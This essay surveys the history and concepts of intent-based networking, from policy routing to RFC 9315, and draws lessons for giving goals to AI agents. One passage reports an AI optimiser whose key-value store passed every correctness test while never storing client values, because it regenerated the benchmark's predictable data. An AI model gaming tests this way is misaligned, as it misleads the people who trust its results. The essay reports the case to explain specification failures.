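# Lessons from intent-based networking for specifying goals to autonomous agents

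## What intent-based networking is and the steps it involves

In intent-based networking, the operator of a computer network states what the network should achieve, and software works out the device settings that achieve it and keeps adjusting them as conditions change. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the network, such as a hospital or telephone company, not someone who only uses it. Engineers have tried versions of this idea since the late 1980s. People who now give tasks in ordinary language to AI agents (language models that plan and act through tools) face much the same problem of specifying goals for machines that then act largely unwatched.

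### Networks in brief

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks of bytes that each carry a header with the destination's address. A link is a connection between two devices, usually a cable or a radio channel. A router is a device that connects several links and passes each packet one step closer to its destination. It looks up the packet's address in a forwarding table, which pairs destinations with next hops (the neighbouring devices that should get the packets). Most entries cover a prefix rather than a single address. A prefix is the opening part of an address, shared by all the machines on one network, and works roughly like a postcode.

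A route is the path a packet takes, and no single router controls all of it. *An Overview of Networks*, a chapter of a university textbook, shows how this can go wrong with five routers in a ring, A–B–C–E–D and back to A. Router D sends packets for B through E and C to avoid its link to A, while router E sends packets for B through D and A. Either path would reach B on its own, but the two choices together create a loop in which D and E pass each packet back and forth.

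The two most important figures for a link are its data rate, in megabits per second (Mb/s), and its delay, in milliseconds (ms). A signal travels about 200 km through cable in a millisecond, so a 5,000 km cable adds 25 ms of delay even if nothing else slows the packet. When packets arrive faster than a link can carry them, they wait in a queue, which adds more delay. Once the queue is full, the router drops packets. File transfers handle this delay and loss fairly well, but live conversations are much more easily disrupted.

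Scarfone and Hoffman's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* describes firewalls as devices or programs that control traffic between networks or machines with different security postures, such as a company's servers and the open Internet. A firewall can act only on traffic that passes through it, so its effectiveness depends on its place in the network as well as its rules.

A network's configuration consists of the settings on its devices, such as forwarding entries, link preferences, firewall rules, and traffic priorities. Someone has to keep these settings consistent with each other across every device, and with the network's purpose.

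### Policy, service model and intent

*Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), better known to engineers as RFC 9315, sets out definitions for the field. It appears in the same series as the Internet's standards but is not a standard. A research group of the Internet Research Task Force agreed on it and published it for information. In the document, "users" means operators.

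Clemm and colleagues define a policy as a set of rules that governs the choices in a system's behaviour. Most policies take the event-condition-action form, in which the system takes a specified action when an event occurs and a condition holds. The operator has to anticipate the event and choose the action in advance. Another drawback they identify is that the rules don't include their purpose, so when two rules conflict, the software has no basis for choosing between them and must rely on a person or on logic outside the policy system.

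A service model represents a service that the network provides, such as home Internet access or a private network between a firm's offices. *Service Models Explained* (Wu, 2018) describes it as a formal representation of the data that describe the service, either as a customer requests it or as the provider describes it to a customer. The model is something like a filled-in order form. It does not specify how to deliver the service or define an outcome for software to maintain without further help.

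Intent is a set of goals that a network should meet and outcomes it should deliver, with nothing about how to achieve them. One particular goal or requirement within it is an intent statement. (The word came from research on self-managing networks, where it meant a kind of high-level policy.) Among the examples that Clemm and colleagues give are these two:

- Keep a given customer's traffic off a particular vendor's equipment, even if service suffers.
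- Make the fullest use of the network even at some cost in delay and lost packets, unless service has fallen 20% or more below its historical average.

Both include guidance on what to give up when goals conflict. Their examples of what does not count as intent include "Configure a given interface with an IP address", which is device configuration, and "Deny traffic to prefix P1 unless it is traffic from prefix P2", which they class as an access policy or a firewall rule.

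The P1 sentence probably fails as a statement of intent because it records a decision someone has already made about which addresses may exchange traffic, and leaves out the reason. Suppose P1 holds patient records and the records later move to P3. The rule would still protect P1, and a system that had only the rule couldn't detect the problem. This failure is not obvious, because the sentence names no device and leaves open which firewall should deny the traffic, so it seems to state what should happen and not how. It also closely resembles one of the document's own examples of intent, which is to steer traffic from one region away from another unless its destination is there.

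In practice, people use "intent" more loosely than this. Clemm and colleagues complain of "intent-washing", the relabelling of older ideas as intent, but they also allow subcategories such as "rule intent", which is just another name for policy rules.

### The cycle

Clemm and colleagues divide the work into fulfilment, which gets the network to do what the operator wants, and assurance, which checks that it does so and continues to. The statement about the customer and the vendor can illustrate the cycle of steps.

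Fulfilment starts when the system ingests the intent by taking the operator's request, ideally over several rounds of dialogue. Several rounds help because the first wording tends to omit details, such as which customer is meant, whether a rented link that crosses the vendor's equipment counts, and how far service may fall. The system then stores the set of validated statements, which Clemm and colleagues call the single source of truth, and later checks refer back to it.

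Translation turns the stored statement into courses of action. Here the software might compute routes that avoid the vendor's routers and choose the settings that produce those routes. Often several courses of action would work, and the software can optimise among them or learn from the results of earlier choices. Orchestration then applies the settings to the devices in a coordinated way.

Assurance begins with monitoring, in which the system collects events, measurements and streams of data from the devices. It then assesses compliance by comparing what it observes with what the stored statement requires. It repeats this check after each change and on an ongoing basis, because a network can stop meeting an intent it once met, which is called drift. For example, routine maintenance might put the customer's traffic back on the vendor's equipment. When the network doesn't comply, the system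 either corrects the configuration or alerts the operator. It also translates statistics about ports and queues into a report in the operator's own terms, such as whether the customer's traffic avoided the vendor's equipment and what was given up to avoid it.

The steps form two loops. The inner loop runs from observation back to planning and configuration without involving a person. In the outer loop, the operator reads the reports and may change or withdraw the intent. The inner loop compares the network with the stored statement of intent, not with what the operator had in mind. If the statement is wrong, an inner loop that works correctly will still hold the network to it, and will even reverse an accidental change that helped. Clemm and colleagues ask for safeguards against faulty statements, including automatic return to an earlier safe state and limits on how far an error can spread.

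Researchers still use the cycle, with some additions. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026), a paper on translation by large language models, lists two more stages between translation and deployment, one to verify the intent and one to detect and resolve conflicts. RFC 9315 mentions both tasks but doesn't make either a separate step.

### Giving a goal to any system that acts by itself

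Clemm and colleagues remark that even a network that manages itself cannot find out on its own what its operator wants it for. It can choose routes and repair faults, but somebody has to tell it the goal. The same holds for a coding agent or an agent that handles refunds. Each will act in situations that the person using it does not foresee or watch, so it needs a statement of that person's goal to guide it.

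In *Agentic AI for Intent-Based Networking*, a July 2026 presentation to the research group behind RFC 9315, Clemm and Eckert (2026) kept the RFC's definition of intent and considered where AI agents would fit in its cycle. They thought agents were a natural fit for recognising and translating intent, as a "Claude Code for Netops" (Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent), provided the agent also gets an inventory of the devices and a map of how they connect. They were less confident about how agents would handle failures, since an agent might leave the network in an undefined state. They also expected the volume of monitoring data to overwhelm language models for the foreseeable future. They left open whether the 2022 RFC needs updating.

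The cycle in RFC 9315 contains an explicit, validated statement that software can compare with the network's behaviour. But an AI agent often works directly from a sentence of ordinary language, without anyone writing down a more exact version.

### Three questions

When a system does something its operator did not want, the fault can lie in different places, and it helps to ask separately:

- Did the recipient understand the request?
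- Does the formal statement capture it?
- Does the system satisfy the statement?

A programming example from *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows a failure of understanding. The instruction is to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Either interpretation can be specified exactly, and a program can meet that specification perfectly but still return a list the person didn't want.

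Capture can fail even when nobody has misread anything. Lahiri also describes a formal statement that the language model GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required that the result contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but an automated check found that an empty result always passes, because the statement never required the result to include the shared elements.

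As for satisfaction, this is the question that testing and proof address, and here a yes can be very firm. What it covers is narrower than it may sound. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, write correct development as two conditions, with ⊨ for "guarantees":

specification ∧ assumptions about the environment ⊨ requirement

program ⊨ specification

They argue that verification against the specification can establish only the lower line. If the specification or the assumptions are wrong, checking the program against them more thoroughly will not reveal the error. In a network, the configuration takes the place of the program, and the assumptions are in the system model, the formal description of devices, links and behaviour that the checking software relies on. So "the system satisfies the statement" always means that it does so in every case the system model covers.

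In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) identify the same limit in failures of AI-written software. They describe an AI optimiser asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. Its program delivered about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on demand. The stated requirements did not include keeping whatever values clients supply, which few people would think to write down, and the test environment used values unlike those of real clients. Fixing one of these faults would have left the other in place.

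Krentsel and colleagues treat everything between the person's intent and the written requirements as a single gap. Dividing it into understanding and capture is useful because the remedies differ. A misreading calls for another conversation with the person who asked, while a few worked examples can reveal a statement that lets an empty list through, without further conversation. The remedies are not entirely separate, though, because somebody must know which examples are right, and as Lahiri says, the only authority on that is the user.

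It is sometimes possible to be certain that a system does what its user wants. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the only requirement is that the output equal the sum modulo 256. A model can include all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If the user also cares about the circuit's power use or its behaviour in heat, that certainty is lost until someone extends both the requirement and the model.

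### A hospital network

An invented example illustrates the steps. A hospital asks its network team to "keep visitors away from patient records and make video consultations work". The network has three sites: the wards (W), where staff and the guest Wi-Fi connect; the firewall site (F); and the data centre (D), which holds the record and video servers.

| Link | Sites it joins | Delay | Data rate |
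|---|---|---|---|
| W–D | wards and data centre | 8 ms | 1,000 Mb/s |
| W–F | wards and firewall site | 6 ms | 1,000 Mb/s |
| F–D | firewall site and data centre | 6 ms | 1,000 Mb/s |

The delays in this example were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. At 200 km per millisecond, a signal would travel through 1,600 km of cable in 8 ms, which is a long distance for one hospital's network. Traffic between the wards and the data centre can take the direct link or go through the firewall site, and the hospital mentions neither path in its request.

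## Standards, research and deployment from 1989 to 2026

In 1989, engineers at such a hospital would have met the request by logging in to each router and firewall and typing commands. Since then, researchers, standards bodies and equipment makers have repeatedly tried to let engineers state a policy or a goal instead. Operators ignored some of these attempts and adopted parts of others, often under a different name, so it is hard to say whether anyone uses intent-based networking.

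### Policy routing and management domains

In *Policy-Based Management* (2007), Boutaba and Aib credit Deborah Estrin with bringing policy into network management in 1985. Estrin was studying organisations that connect their internal networks, and wanted the gateways between them to enforce rules such as letting only MIT's computer science researchers reach the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Packet headers gave the location of the destination, but enforcing such a rule required information about which organisation and what kind of user the packet came from.

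In 1989 David Clark proposed a policy routing system to give each customer a route that met requirements on authorisation, quality and cost. The Internet would be divided into administrative regions, and each region would list whose traffic it would carry and on what terms. A machine that wanted to send packets beyond its own region would request a route from a policy server. The server would find the routes that every region along the way permitted and pick the cheapest one that met the request. The packets would carry the route so that gateways could check it. Clark doubted that software could do all this alone and expected administrators to help create the routes.

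The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) appeared in the same year and went on to connect the separately run networks that make up the Internet. It lets operators route traffic by policy, for instance by avoiding a network they distrust. But the policy is separate from the protocol, and engineers enter it by hand on each router. Operators therefore got policy routing through configuration, without the explicit terms that Clark wanted servers to search.

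Morris Sloman's group at Imperial College London had been working on a more general idea since 1988. They grouped resources into domains, each with a shared policy and a manager who could change it. An administrator could then write one policy for a thousand machines. The group's best-known product was Ponder, a policy language published in 2000. Its four basic kinds of policy permit an action, require it, tell someone to refrain from it, or delegate the right to perform it. Policies that require an action are event-condition-action rules. Ponder influenced a simplified policy language that an industry body proposed in 2007, but Boutaba and Aib name no operator that ran its network on Ponder.

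Bell Labs' Policy Description Language of 1999 came closer to everyday use. Engineers there used it to manage SARAS, a telephone switch built in software. A sample rule puts a switch into overload mode when the ratio of timeouts to calls made passes a threshold. The setting was favourable because the rule covered one kind of machine and was written within the same company as the switch.

### The IETF and DMTF policy framework

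By the late 1990s IBM, HP, Intel, Microsoft and other large companies had taken an interest. Two standards bodies set out to make policies work across devices from different vendors. They were the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the Internet's technical standards, and the Distributed Management Task Force (DMTF), an industry body for systems management. Their framework had four main parts:

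- a management tool, in which an administrator writes and edits policies;
- a repository, which stores them;
- a policy decision point, usually a server, which fetches the policies, interprets them and decides which settings should apply;
- policy enforcement points, which are the routers, firewalls and other machines that carry out the decisions.

The Common Open Policy Service (COPS) protocol connected the decision point to the enforcement points. In its original mode, a router that encountered a new situation sent the server a request and waited for a decision. The extension for provisioning, COPS-PR, let the server send settings in advance. Each device kept these settings in a structured store called a policy information base (PIB).

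The Policy Core Information Model (PCIM), which the IETF published in 2001, supplied a vendor-neutral vocabulary for the policies themselves. It was extremely wordy. Boutaba and Aib take a policy with five conditions and four actions, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

(C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3) ∨ (C4 ∧ C5) ⇒ A1, A2, A3, A4

They count at least ten classes, or types of object, needed to write it down: five for the conditions, four for the actions and one for the policy. The count leaves out the objects that link these.

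The main use that people had in mind was quality of service, which means treating some traffic better than other traffic when links are busy. Boutaba and Aib show one such policy in two forms. In ordinary language, applications in the human resources department should get better service than simple web applications, unless the web application is an executive's. In the formal version, software applies these steps to packets travelling to or from the department:

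1. If either address belongs to the executives' set, give the packet high priority.
2. Otherwise, if the packet is web traffic, give it low priority.
3. Otherwise, give it default priority.

The two forms don't match, which is a failure of capture even in a five-line example. The sentence makes an exception for executives' web applications, but step 1 raises the priority of everything on an executive's machine, including a nightly backup. It also identifies executives by their machines' addresses, so an executive who borrows a colleague's laptop loses the exception. Boutaba and Aib offer the rule only as one possible formulation, to illustrate levels of abstraction, so they may not have been trying for an exact match.

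Few networks wanted quality of service enough to pay for it. In *Why Premium IP Service Has Not Deployed (and Probably Never Will)*, Benjamin Teitelbaum and Stanislav Shalunov (2002) explained why Internet2, the American universities' network consortium, had stalled in its attempt to offer a service that would behave like a private leased line, with a firm guarantee against congestion. Such a guarantee is worth little until every network on the path supports it, so the first operator to invest gains almost nothing. It also requires operators to police traffic at the edges of their networks and manage much new complexity. Adding capacity was usually simpler, and on an uncongested link the customer could not tell premium service from ordinary service. These problems were not caused by the policy framework, but they left its leading application with few buyers.

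### What operators asked for in 2002

During 2001, several operators told the IETF's protocol developers that their work was not meeting operators' needs, especially for configuration. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the Internet's long-term design, responded by inviting about 25 people from both groups to a three-day workshop in Reston, Virginia, in June 2002. *Overview of the 2002 IAB Network Management Workshop* (Schönwälder, 2003; RFC 3535) recorded what they said. It noted that nobody had yet published a clear account of operators' requirements, well over a decade after the work on policy routing.

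The operators produced 14 requirements, starting with ease of use, and did not ask for a policy language. They wanted to concentrate on the network as a whole instead of individual devices. They also wanted to change several devices in one transaction, move between configurations with as little disruption as possible, and keep settings chosen by people separate from values learned by devices. Several requests concerned everyday details. For example, devices should not reorder lists of firewall rules unnecessarily, because that prevents engineers from using ordinary text tools to compare two versions of a file.

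Schönwälder reports a "semantic mismatch" between how operators see their work and the view built into their tools. Operators think in tasks, but the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP), which dates from the late 1980s, presents each device as a large collection of variables to read or set. If the hospital's engineers wanted to keep guests away from the record server, SNMP would give them tables of interfaces and addresses without showing which ones to change or in what order. Participants compared the published catalogues of variables to a list of ingredients without a recipe. Software could in principle translate tasks into changes to variables, but writing it was expensive. The command line's commands resembled tasks, though programs found it awkward to use and the same command could behave differently on two devices from one vendor.

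The participants also concluded that operators won't use a programmatic interface unless it covers everything a device can do. If an interface handles nine tasks out of ten, the operator still needs the command line for the tenth, along with the staff, scripts and access rights that go with it. With those already in place, the operator may as well use the command line for the other nine. Vendors saw no benefit in duplicating every command in a standard form, and they added features faster than standards bodies could describe them.

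COPS-PR had strengths by the operators' own criteria. A device accepted or rejected a set of changes as a whole, and after a failure it was supposed to return to its last good state. But like SNMP, COPS-PR focused on data, and at the time of the workshop it had no standard PIBs to carry. The verdicts on COPS-PR and on the Common Information Model (CIM), the DMTF's larger scheme from which PCIM grew, stopped short of outright rejection. The table compares them with two proposals that did well and includes the outcomes that *RFC 3535, 20 Years Later* (Boucadair, Murillo and colleagues, 2024) traced.

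| Proposal for the IETF | Operators | Protocol developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not focus resources on CIM extensions | Split consensus | Rough consensus | The IETF spent nothing on them |
| Do not spend resources on COPS-PR | Very limited experience, but felt it might be a waste | Rough consensus | The IETF reclassified it as Historic |
| Do not spend resources on defining PIBs | Rough consensus that they did not care | Rough consensus | The IETF reclassified the PIB language and three PIBs as Historic |
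| Standardise ways to manage configuration | Strong consensus | Strong consensus | NETCONF, YANG and related standards |
| Develop configuration technology based on XML, a structured text format | Strong consensus | Rough consensus | Done |

The workshop made formal recommendations of the last two proposals only. For the others it recorded the state of opinion and made no recommendation.

The IETF's policy working group was inactive after 2004. COPS survived only in specifications for multimedia services on mobile networks. Boutaba and Aib, who were sympathetic to the field, wrote in 2007 that there was "still no real large-scale deployment" of policy-based management. They recommended more research on methods for deciding when to use policies, tools for refinement and analysis, and simulators. The operators in Reston, however, had asked for transactions, text files and full coverage. Better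 refinement tools would have helped people who already wanted to write high-level policies, but they probably would not have won over operators who complained that the layer underneath was incomplete.

### NETCONF, YANG and the command line

NETCONF, the Network Configuration Protocol, is the most direct result of the workshop. It lets software read a device's configuration separately from its measurements and, on devices that support it, check a set of changes before applying them together. Engineers use its companion language, YANG, to write data models, which list the settings and readings of a device or service with their names, types and permitted values. NETCONF and YANG kept the 2002 requirements about transactions and about separating kinds of data, but they left out the policy decision point. A NETCONF message can configure a firewall to block an address, but it does not include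 the sender's reason for blocking it.

*Report from the IAB Workshop on the Next Era of Network Management* (Hardaker and Dhody, 2026) describes a follow-up meeting that the Internet Architecture Board held online in December 2024. Participants agreed that managing networks through data models is generally a success where operators have it and can use it. They also agreed that the protocols, models and tools still do not meet the ease-of-use requirement, that NETCONF and YANG coverage is incomplete on many devices, and that many networks still rely heavily on the command line for configuration. In a survey for the workshop, operators' most popular configuration tools were the command line and Ansible, a program that runs scripted changes across many machines. Their preferred configuration protocol was NETCONF. Participants could not agree on whether NETCONF has succeeded in larger deployments.

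Coverage is still poor partly because vendors compete on features that standards don't describe. In *An Update of Operators Requirements on Network Management Protocols and Modelling*, Boucadair (2026) counts 13,661 proprietary YANG modules and 991 standard ones. Standards also arrive late. The IETF published one routing protocol extension in December 2019 but needed about five more years for the matching YANG module, and it has been working on its BGP module for more than a decade. An operator who buys a router for its newest feature therefore has to use the vendor's own model or the command line. Several operators told the workshop's organisers that standard models must not hide such features, because they are often why the operators chose the vendor.

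Boucadair reports that vendors have not widely implemented the IETF's device models, in contrast to its models of services and whole networks. Operators therefore use proprietary software to turn a service model into device settings, with no general programmatic way to ensure that nothing is lost in translation. Boucadair asks for mappings without loss or, failing that, a way to detect and expose what was lost. Any system that works from a stated goal would benefit from this. For example, if a customer's order specifies a backup path and the device model has no field for it, the network can match its device-level settings exactly and still lack the backup.

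### Autonomic computing and the first intent interfaces

IBM launched its autonomic computing initiative in 2001, before the IETF's policy work had faded. Some systems had grown to millions of lines of code, and IBM argued that they would have to manage themselves under high-level guidance from people. Its central component, the autonomic manager, runs a loop that monitors a resource, analyses its condition, plans a response and executes it, much like RFC 9315's inner loop. IBM also wanted people to be able to specify goals or the relative value of different outcomes, as well as rules for action. In 2005 it released PMAC, a software platform for building programs that take guidance from policies. Boutaba and Aib describe the platform and its two policy languages but report no large network that ran on them.

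Two IETF groups continued parts of this programme in the following decade. ANIMA, which began in 2014, worked on networks that configure themselves. It standardised ways for devices to discover each other, prove their identity and communicate securely, and it left intent for later. SUPA worked on general policy models, a subject close to PCIM's, but closed without standardising them. ANIMA's choice looks sounder in view of the 2002 workshop, since secure communication between devices is useful even to an operator who never states an intent.

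Meanwhile, software-defined networking had changed what a policy server could do by moving forwarding decisions out of individual switches and into a controller, a central program with a view of the whole network. In 2016 the Open Networking Foundation (ONF), an industry group promoting the approach, published principles for an interface through which applications would send intents to a controller. ONOS, an open-source controller, had a working version of the idea. An application requested a connection between two points, and the controller computed a path, installed the forwarding entries and computed another path if a link failed. OpenDaylight, a rival project whose founding members included Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, also hosted work on intents, but that work did not become a lasting part of its controller.

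One of OpenDaylight's projects used NEMO, a language for describing what an application needs from a network. NEMO never advanced beyond an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone renews it. ONOS's intents worked well partly because they were so limited. An intent to connect two named points lets the software choose the path, but the user must already know which points to connect and cannot express why they need connecting.

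### The products of 2017

Equipment makers gave the idea its present name and most of its publicity. The Next Platform, a trade publication, described the market shortly after Cisco began a large campaign for intent-based networking in 2017. Cisco's offering had three parts, which translated the administrator's intent into policies, activated those policies across the network, and checked that the network was following them (assurance). The assurance products came last, at the start of 2018. One of them built a mathematical model of a data centre so that software could check every possible case. Other companies were also selling this kind of verification. Juniper released programs that automated specific tasks, such as setting up connections with neighbouring networks. Apstra, a smaller company, sold an operating system that stored the administrator's intent alongside the configuration and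 measurements and compared them continuously.

The publication judged that the technology was not yet fully developed. It reported that large cloud and telephone companies had embraced software-defined networking, while other businesses had been slow to adopt it because it was complex and they lacked the skills. This was awkward for a product meant to make networks simpler, because the organisations that most needed simplicity found the new layer hard to run, and those most able to adopt it already had engineers who could write such software themselves.

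Ivan Pepelnjak, a networking consultant and persistent critic of the term "intent-based networking", thought it meant nothing. In *Intent-Based Networking: Another Victim of Sturgeon's Law* (2020), he noted that a common definition requires an abstract view of the network, continuous validation and autonomous repair, and that any decent routing protocol provides all three. Decades earlier, vendors had sold systems with plenty of abstraction, and sometimes validation, as provisioning, orchestration or service management systems. Operators could also buy Cariden MATE, a planning tool that proposed changes to the network. Cariden's engineers told Pepelnjak that no sensible customer let it apply those changes without human review.

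The comparison with routing protocols is only partly fair, as the hospital example shows. If engineers use delay as the cost of each link, a routing protocol will send traffic from the wards to the data centre over the direct link, at 8 ms, rather than through the firewall site, at 6 + 6 = 12 ms. If the direct link fails, the protocol will switch to the other path automatically, which is the kind of self-correcting loop that RFC 9315 calls for. But the protocol's designers fixed its goal, which is to find the cheapest path, and the hospital can adjust only the costs. It cannot give the protocol a requirement about visitors and patient records, and here the protocol would send guests' traffic over the direct link, bypassing the firewall site. Pepelnjak's point about provisioning systems is stronger, because those systems did take orders in a customer's terms.

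### Definitions and telecom standards

RFC 9315 came out in 2022, five years after the marketing campaign, and that timing helps explain its criticism of "intent-washing". A companion document, RFC 9316, classifies intents by criteria such as who states them and what kind of network they concern. Both documents came from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart, and neither is a standard.

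Telecom companies have gone further with formal specifications. The TM Forum, an association of telephone companies and their suppliers, has published a common model for intents and an interface, TMF921, that lets one management system pass an intent to another. 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks, has its own intent-driven management specification, TS 28.312. Both efforts are still active. The standards are mostly for exchanges between machines, such as a business system requesting a certain level of service from a radio network in a certain area, so the user who states the intent may be another program.

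A published specification shows that companies thought an interface worth agreeing on, but it shows little about how many networks use it. *Use Cases and Practices for Intent-Based Networking* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the IRTF's network management group, describes eight areas of use but gives no deployment counts for any of them, although its contributors work for China Mobile, Telefónica and Huawei as well as universities. TS 28.312 appears as the format for stating intents in a proposed design for managing small connected devices on 5G networks. The survey for the 2024 workshop ranked tools and protocols, but Hardaker and Dhody report no figure from it for intent systems. As of 2026, the telecom specifications are current and maintained, but the public record from operators and standards bodies does not support any percentage for their adoption.

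### Lessons from building such systems

Yao and colleagues begin from what they call "a big gap" between defining the functions of an intent-based system and building a realistic one. Much of their report concerns the first step, in which users express their intent to the system. Templates are easy to fill in, but they cover only the requests that their designers foresaw. Natural language lets people ask for anything, but the translator then has to work out what they meant. Special-purpose languages such as NEMO fall between the two, and in practice their users already need to know about networks. The full-coverage problem of 2002 recurs here at a higher level, since a user whose request fits no template has to go back to an engineer.

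One intent-based networking platform was demonstrated with a request to carry an ordinary video service from a user in Beijing to one in Nanjing, with a limit on how long the request should take to carry out. Software turned the sentence into pairs of names and values and displayed them on a web page. It then searched a repository for existing policies that could together meet the request, and assembled a chain of functions such as address translation and a firewall. The display matters because it lets the user check the software's interpretation against the request before anything changes. The software could combine only policies that were already in the repository.

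Yao and colleagues suggest monitoring the network with two thresholds for delay. The system samples 20% of the traffic when delay is below the lower threshold and 60% when it is between the two. When delay is above the upper threshold, where customers feel the effect, the system samples all traffic and collects logs from all the equipment. Sampling less saves effort while the network is healthy, but it also makes brief faults that affect few packets easier to miss. Yao and colleagues recognise this trade-off and note that bursts lasting only milliseconds need more frequent sampling.

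They list three difficulties that remain open, using chains of network functions as the example:

- keeping a service stable when the network's layout keeps changing, as it does when some of the links run through satellites;
- managing a service that crosses networks under different control;
- deploying it when resources are scarce, where the system may have to negotiate a lesser intent with the user.

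People still take part at every stage. Yao and colleagues want to end this, and expect language models, supported by structured stores of knowledge, to reduce human involvement and perhaps remove it completely. But to make AI agents trustworthy, they propose that an agent check each action first and a person then approve it. Cariden's customers used their planning tool in a similar way years earlier. The goal of removing people is compatible with manual approval if the approval is temporary, but the draft gives no test for when an operator could safely drop it.

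### Whether anyone uses it

In April 2026, William Herrin asked whether any Internet provider used intent-based networking at all. He was writing on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), where engineers from Internet providers share their experience. His question was a reply to *Operational feedback on policy redundancy* (Anwar, 2026), in which a doctoral student at the University of Illinois asked about redundant and conflicting goals in a large set of intents from a working network. Intent-based networking seemed to Herrin an easy way to get into serious trouble, because running a provider's network is largely a matter of managing how things break.

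Shane Ronan (2026) answered that a very large American provider of Internet, telephone and wireless service was using intent-based systems "all over the place". Tom Beecher (2026) called the whole idea "the love child of a failed network engineer, and an MBA". Nick Hilliard (2026), also sceptical, argued that optimising any system for a specific outcome has drawbacks, and expected them here to be complexity, less consistent routing and long-term maintenance. These problems might go unnoticed in a small network with simple edges. In a larger one, engineers would eventually have to undo the complicated configuration, which is risky and often interrupts service. Hilliard thought intent-based networking was relevant mostly to small and medium-sized businesses, and added that its use by some larger networks did not change that assessment.

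These messages are weak evidence. Ronan did not name the company or describe its systems, and Beecher offered a joke. Anwar's data came from what Anwar described as an intent-based network in production at an enterprise, which at least shows that such networks exist outside laboratories and fits Hilliard's guess about where to find them. Hilliard's argument would hold even if Ronan is entirely right, since a large company can use something widely and pay too much for it. The argument's weak point is its example of an intent, improving delay or data rate to one particular destination. Hilliard's objection has less force against a statement that guests must never reach the record server, because that statement doesn't tune the network in the same way.

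Part of the disagreement is about what to count. COPS-PR, PIBs and SUPA's policy models plainly failed to win adoption. No successor under another name does the same job in the same way, and the IETF has formally retired the first two. Other ideas spread without their original labels. Operators apply routing policy in BGP every day, and COPS-PR's all-or-nothing changes have a close counterpart in NETCONF. Hardaker and Dhody also report that some operators now work only with service models and let an adaptation layer produce each device's settings. Those operators would probably call this automation, though an equipment maker might well sell it as intent.

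Under RFC 9315's definitions, a service model with an adaptation layer is not yet intent, because it doesn't continually check the outcome. There is less evidence that operators have added this check. Deutsche Telekom's engineers told the 2024 workshop that YANG models work well for setting up services but are not yet stable enough to validate them in operation. Boucadair reports similar trouble with measurements. The operators in one group all said that it takes days or weeks to get from subscribing to a device's YANG data to having it in usable form. An inner loop that must detect unmet intent within seconds cannot run on such data, so many operators have automated fulfilment but still rely on older monitoring tools and people for assurance.

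## Choosing whether to state a rule, a goal or a utility function

An operator who wants software to run part of a network must choose what kind of statement to give it. In 2004 Jeffrey Kephart and William Walsh, of IBM's autonomic computing programme, distinguished three kinds by what each specifies about a system's states and actions. A state describes the system at one moment, such as which links work and how much traffic each carries. An action is anything the software can do to change the system.

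Suppose the software can take any of three actions, each leading to a different state. An action policy specifies the action to take. A goal policy specifies the acceptable states, and the software must find an action that reaches one of them. A utility function gives every state a number, and the software takes the action that leads to the state with the highest number. *Characterizing Problems for Realizing Policies in Self-Adaptive and Self-Managing Systems* (Balasubramanian, Desmarais and colleagues, 2011) traces these three types to a standard classification of AI agents as reflex, goal-based and utility-based.

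Action policies are event-condition-action rules, like those in Ponder. The person who writes the rules does all the reasoning, so the software doesn't need a model of what will happen next, but that person has to know the system's low-level details and foresee the exceptions. *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) gives the example of a rule to update an operating system's patches every four months. The rule looks easy to program, but administrators often have good reasons to wait, such as doubts about compatibility or a system too busy to shut down.

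A goal policy leaves the software to work out the actions, so the software needs a model of the system that predicts the state each action will lead to. A goal separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the states within either group, so it can't guide the choice when no acceptable state is reachable or when many are. *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* (Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, 2004) points out that nothing directs a system to improve further once it has met its goal.

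A utility function covers both cases, but the software needs a model good enough to predict how well each option will perform, and a method for finding the best one. The operator also has to supply the values. If they are wrong, the software will optimize for the wrong thing, and the error can affect every decision, not just the one case that a bad rule covers.

### The hospital with one link down

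Suppose the hospital's direct link between the wards and the data centre (W–D) fails. All traffic between those sites now goes through the firewall site, over links that carry 1,000 Mb/s. Video consultations need 600 Mb/s and transfers of patient records need another 600, so the goals are v ≥ 600 and r ≥ 600, where v and r are the data rates for video and records. The hospital can't meet both, because together they require 1,200 Mb/s. It could meet either one, or split the capacity evenly and meet neither, but the goals don't rank these options.

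A utility function can choose between them:

U = a·min(v/600, 1) + b·min(r/600, 1), where v + r = 1,000

The weights a and b are the values of full service for video and for records. Each service earns credit in proportion to how much of its need it gets, and earns nothing extra above 600 Mb/s. The best division is always at one of two extremes unless the weights are equal:

| Weights | Video 600, records 400 | Video 400, records 600 |
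|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 4 | 10 + 2.67 = **12.67** | 6.67 + 4 = 10.67 |
| a = 10, b = 12 | 10 + 8 = 18.00 | 6.67 + 12 = **18.67** |

Raising b from 4 to 12 moves the whole 200 Mb/s shortfall from records to video. The switch happens at b = 10, so 9.9 and 10.1 give opposite results, though staff would probably struggle to justify either figure. But 4 and 9 give the same division. Here the staff need only decide which service should run short, which is easier than deciding how much each is worth, though the answer may well differ between a busy clinic and the middle of the night.

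The formula also implicitly assumes that 400 Mb/s of video is two-thirds as good as 600. That may be right if the hospital can postpone a third of its consultations, but not if every picture freezes at the lower rate. Suppose instead that video is worth 10 at 600 Mb/s and nothing at any lower rate. With b = 12, the division that favours video still scores 18, but the one that favours records now scores only 12. The division that favours records would score higher only if b were above 30.

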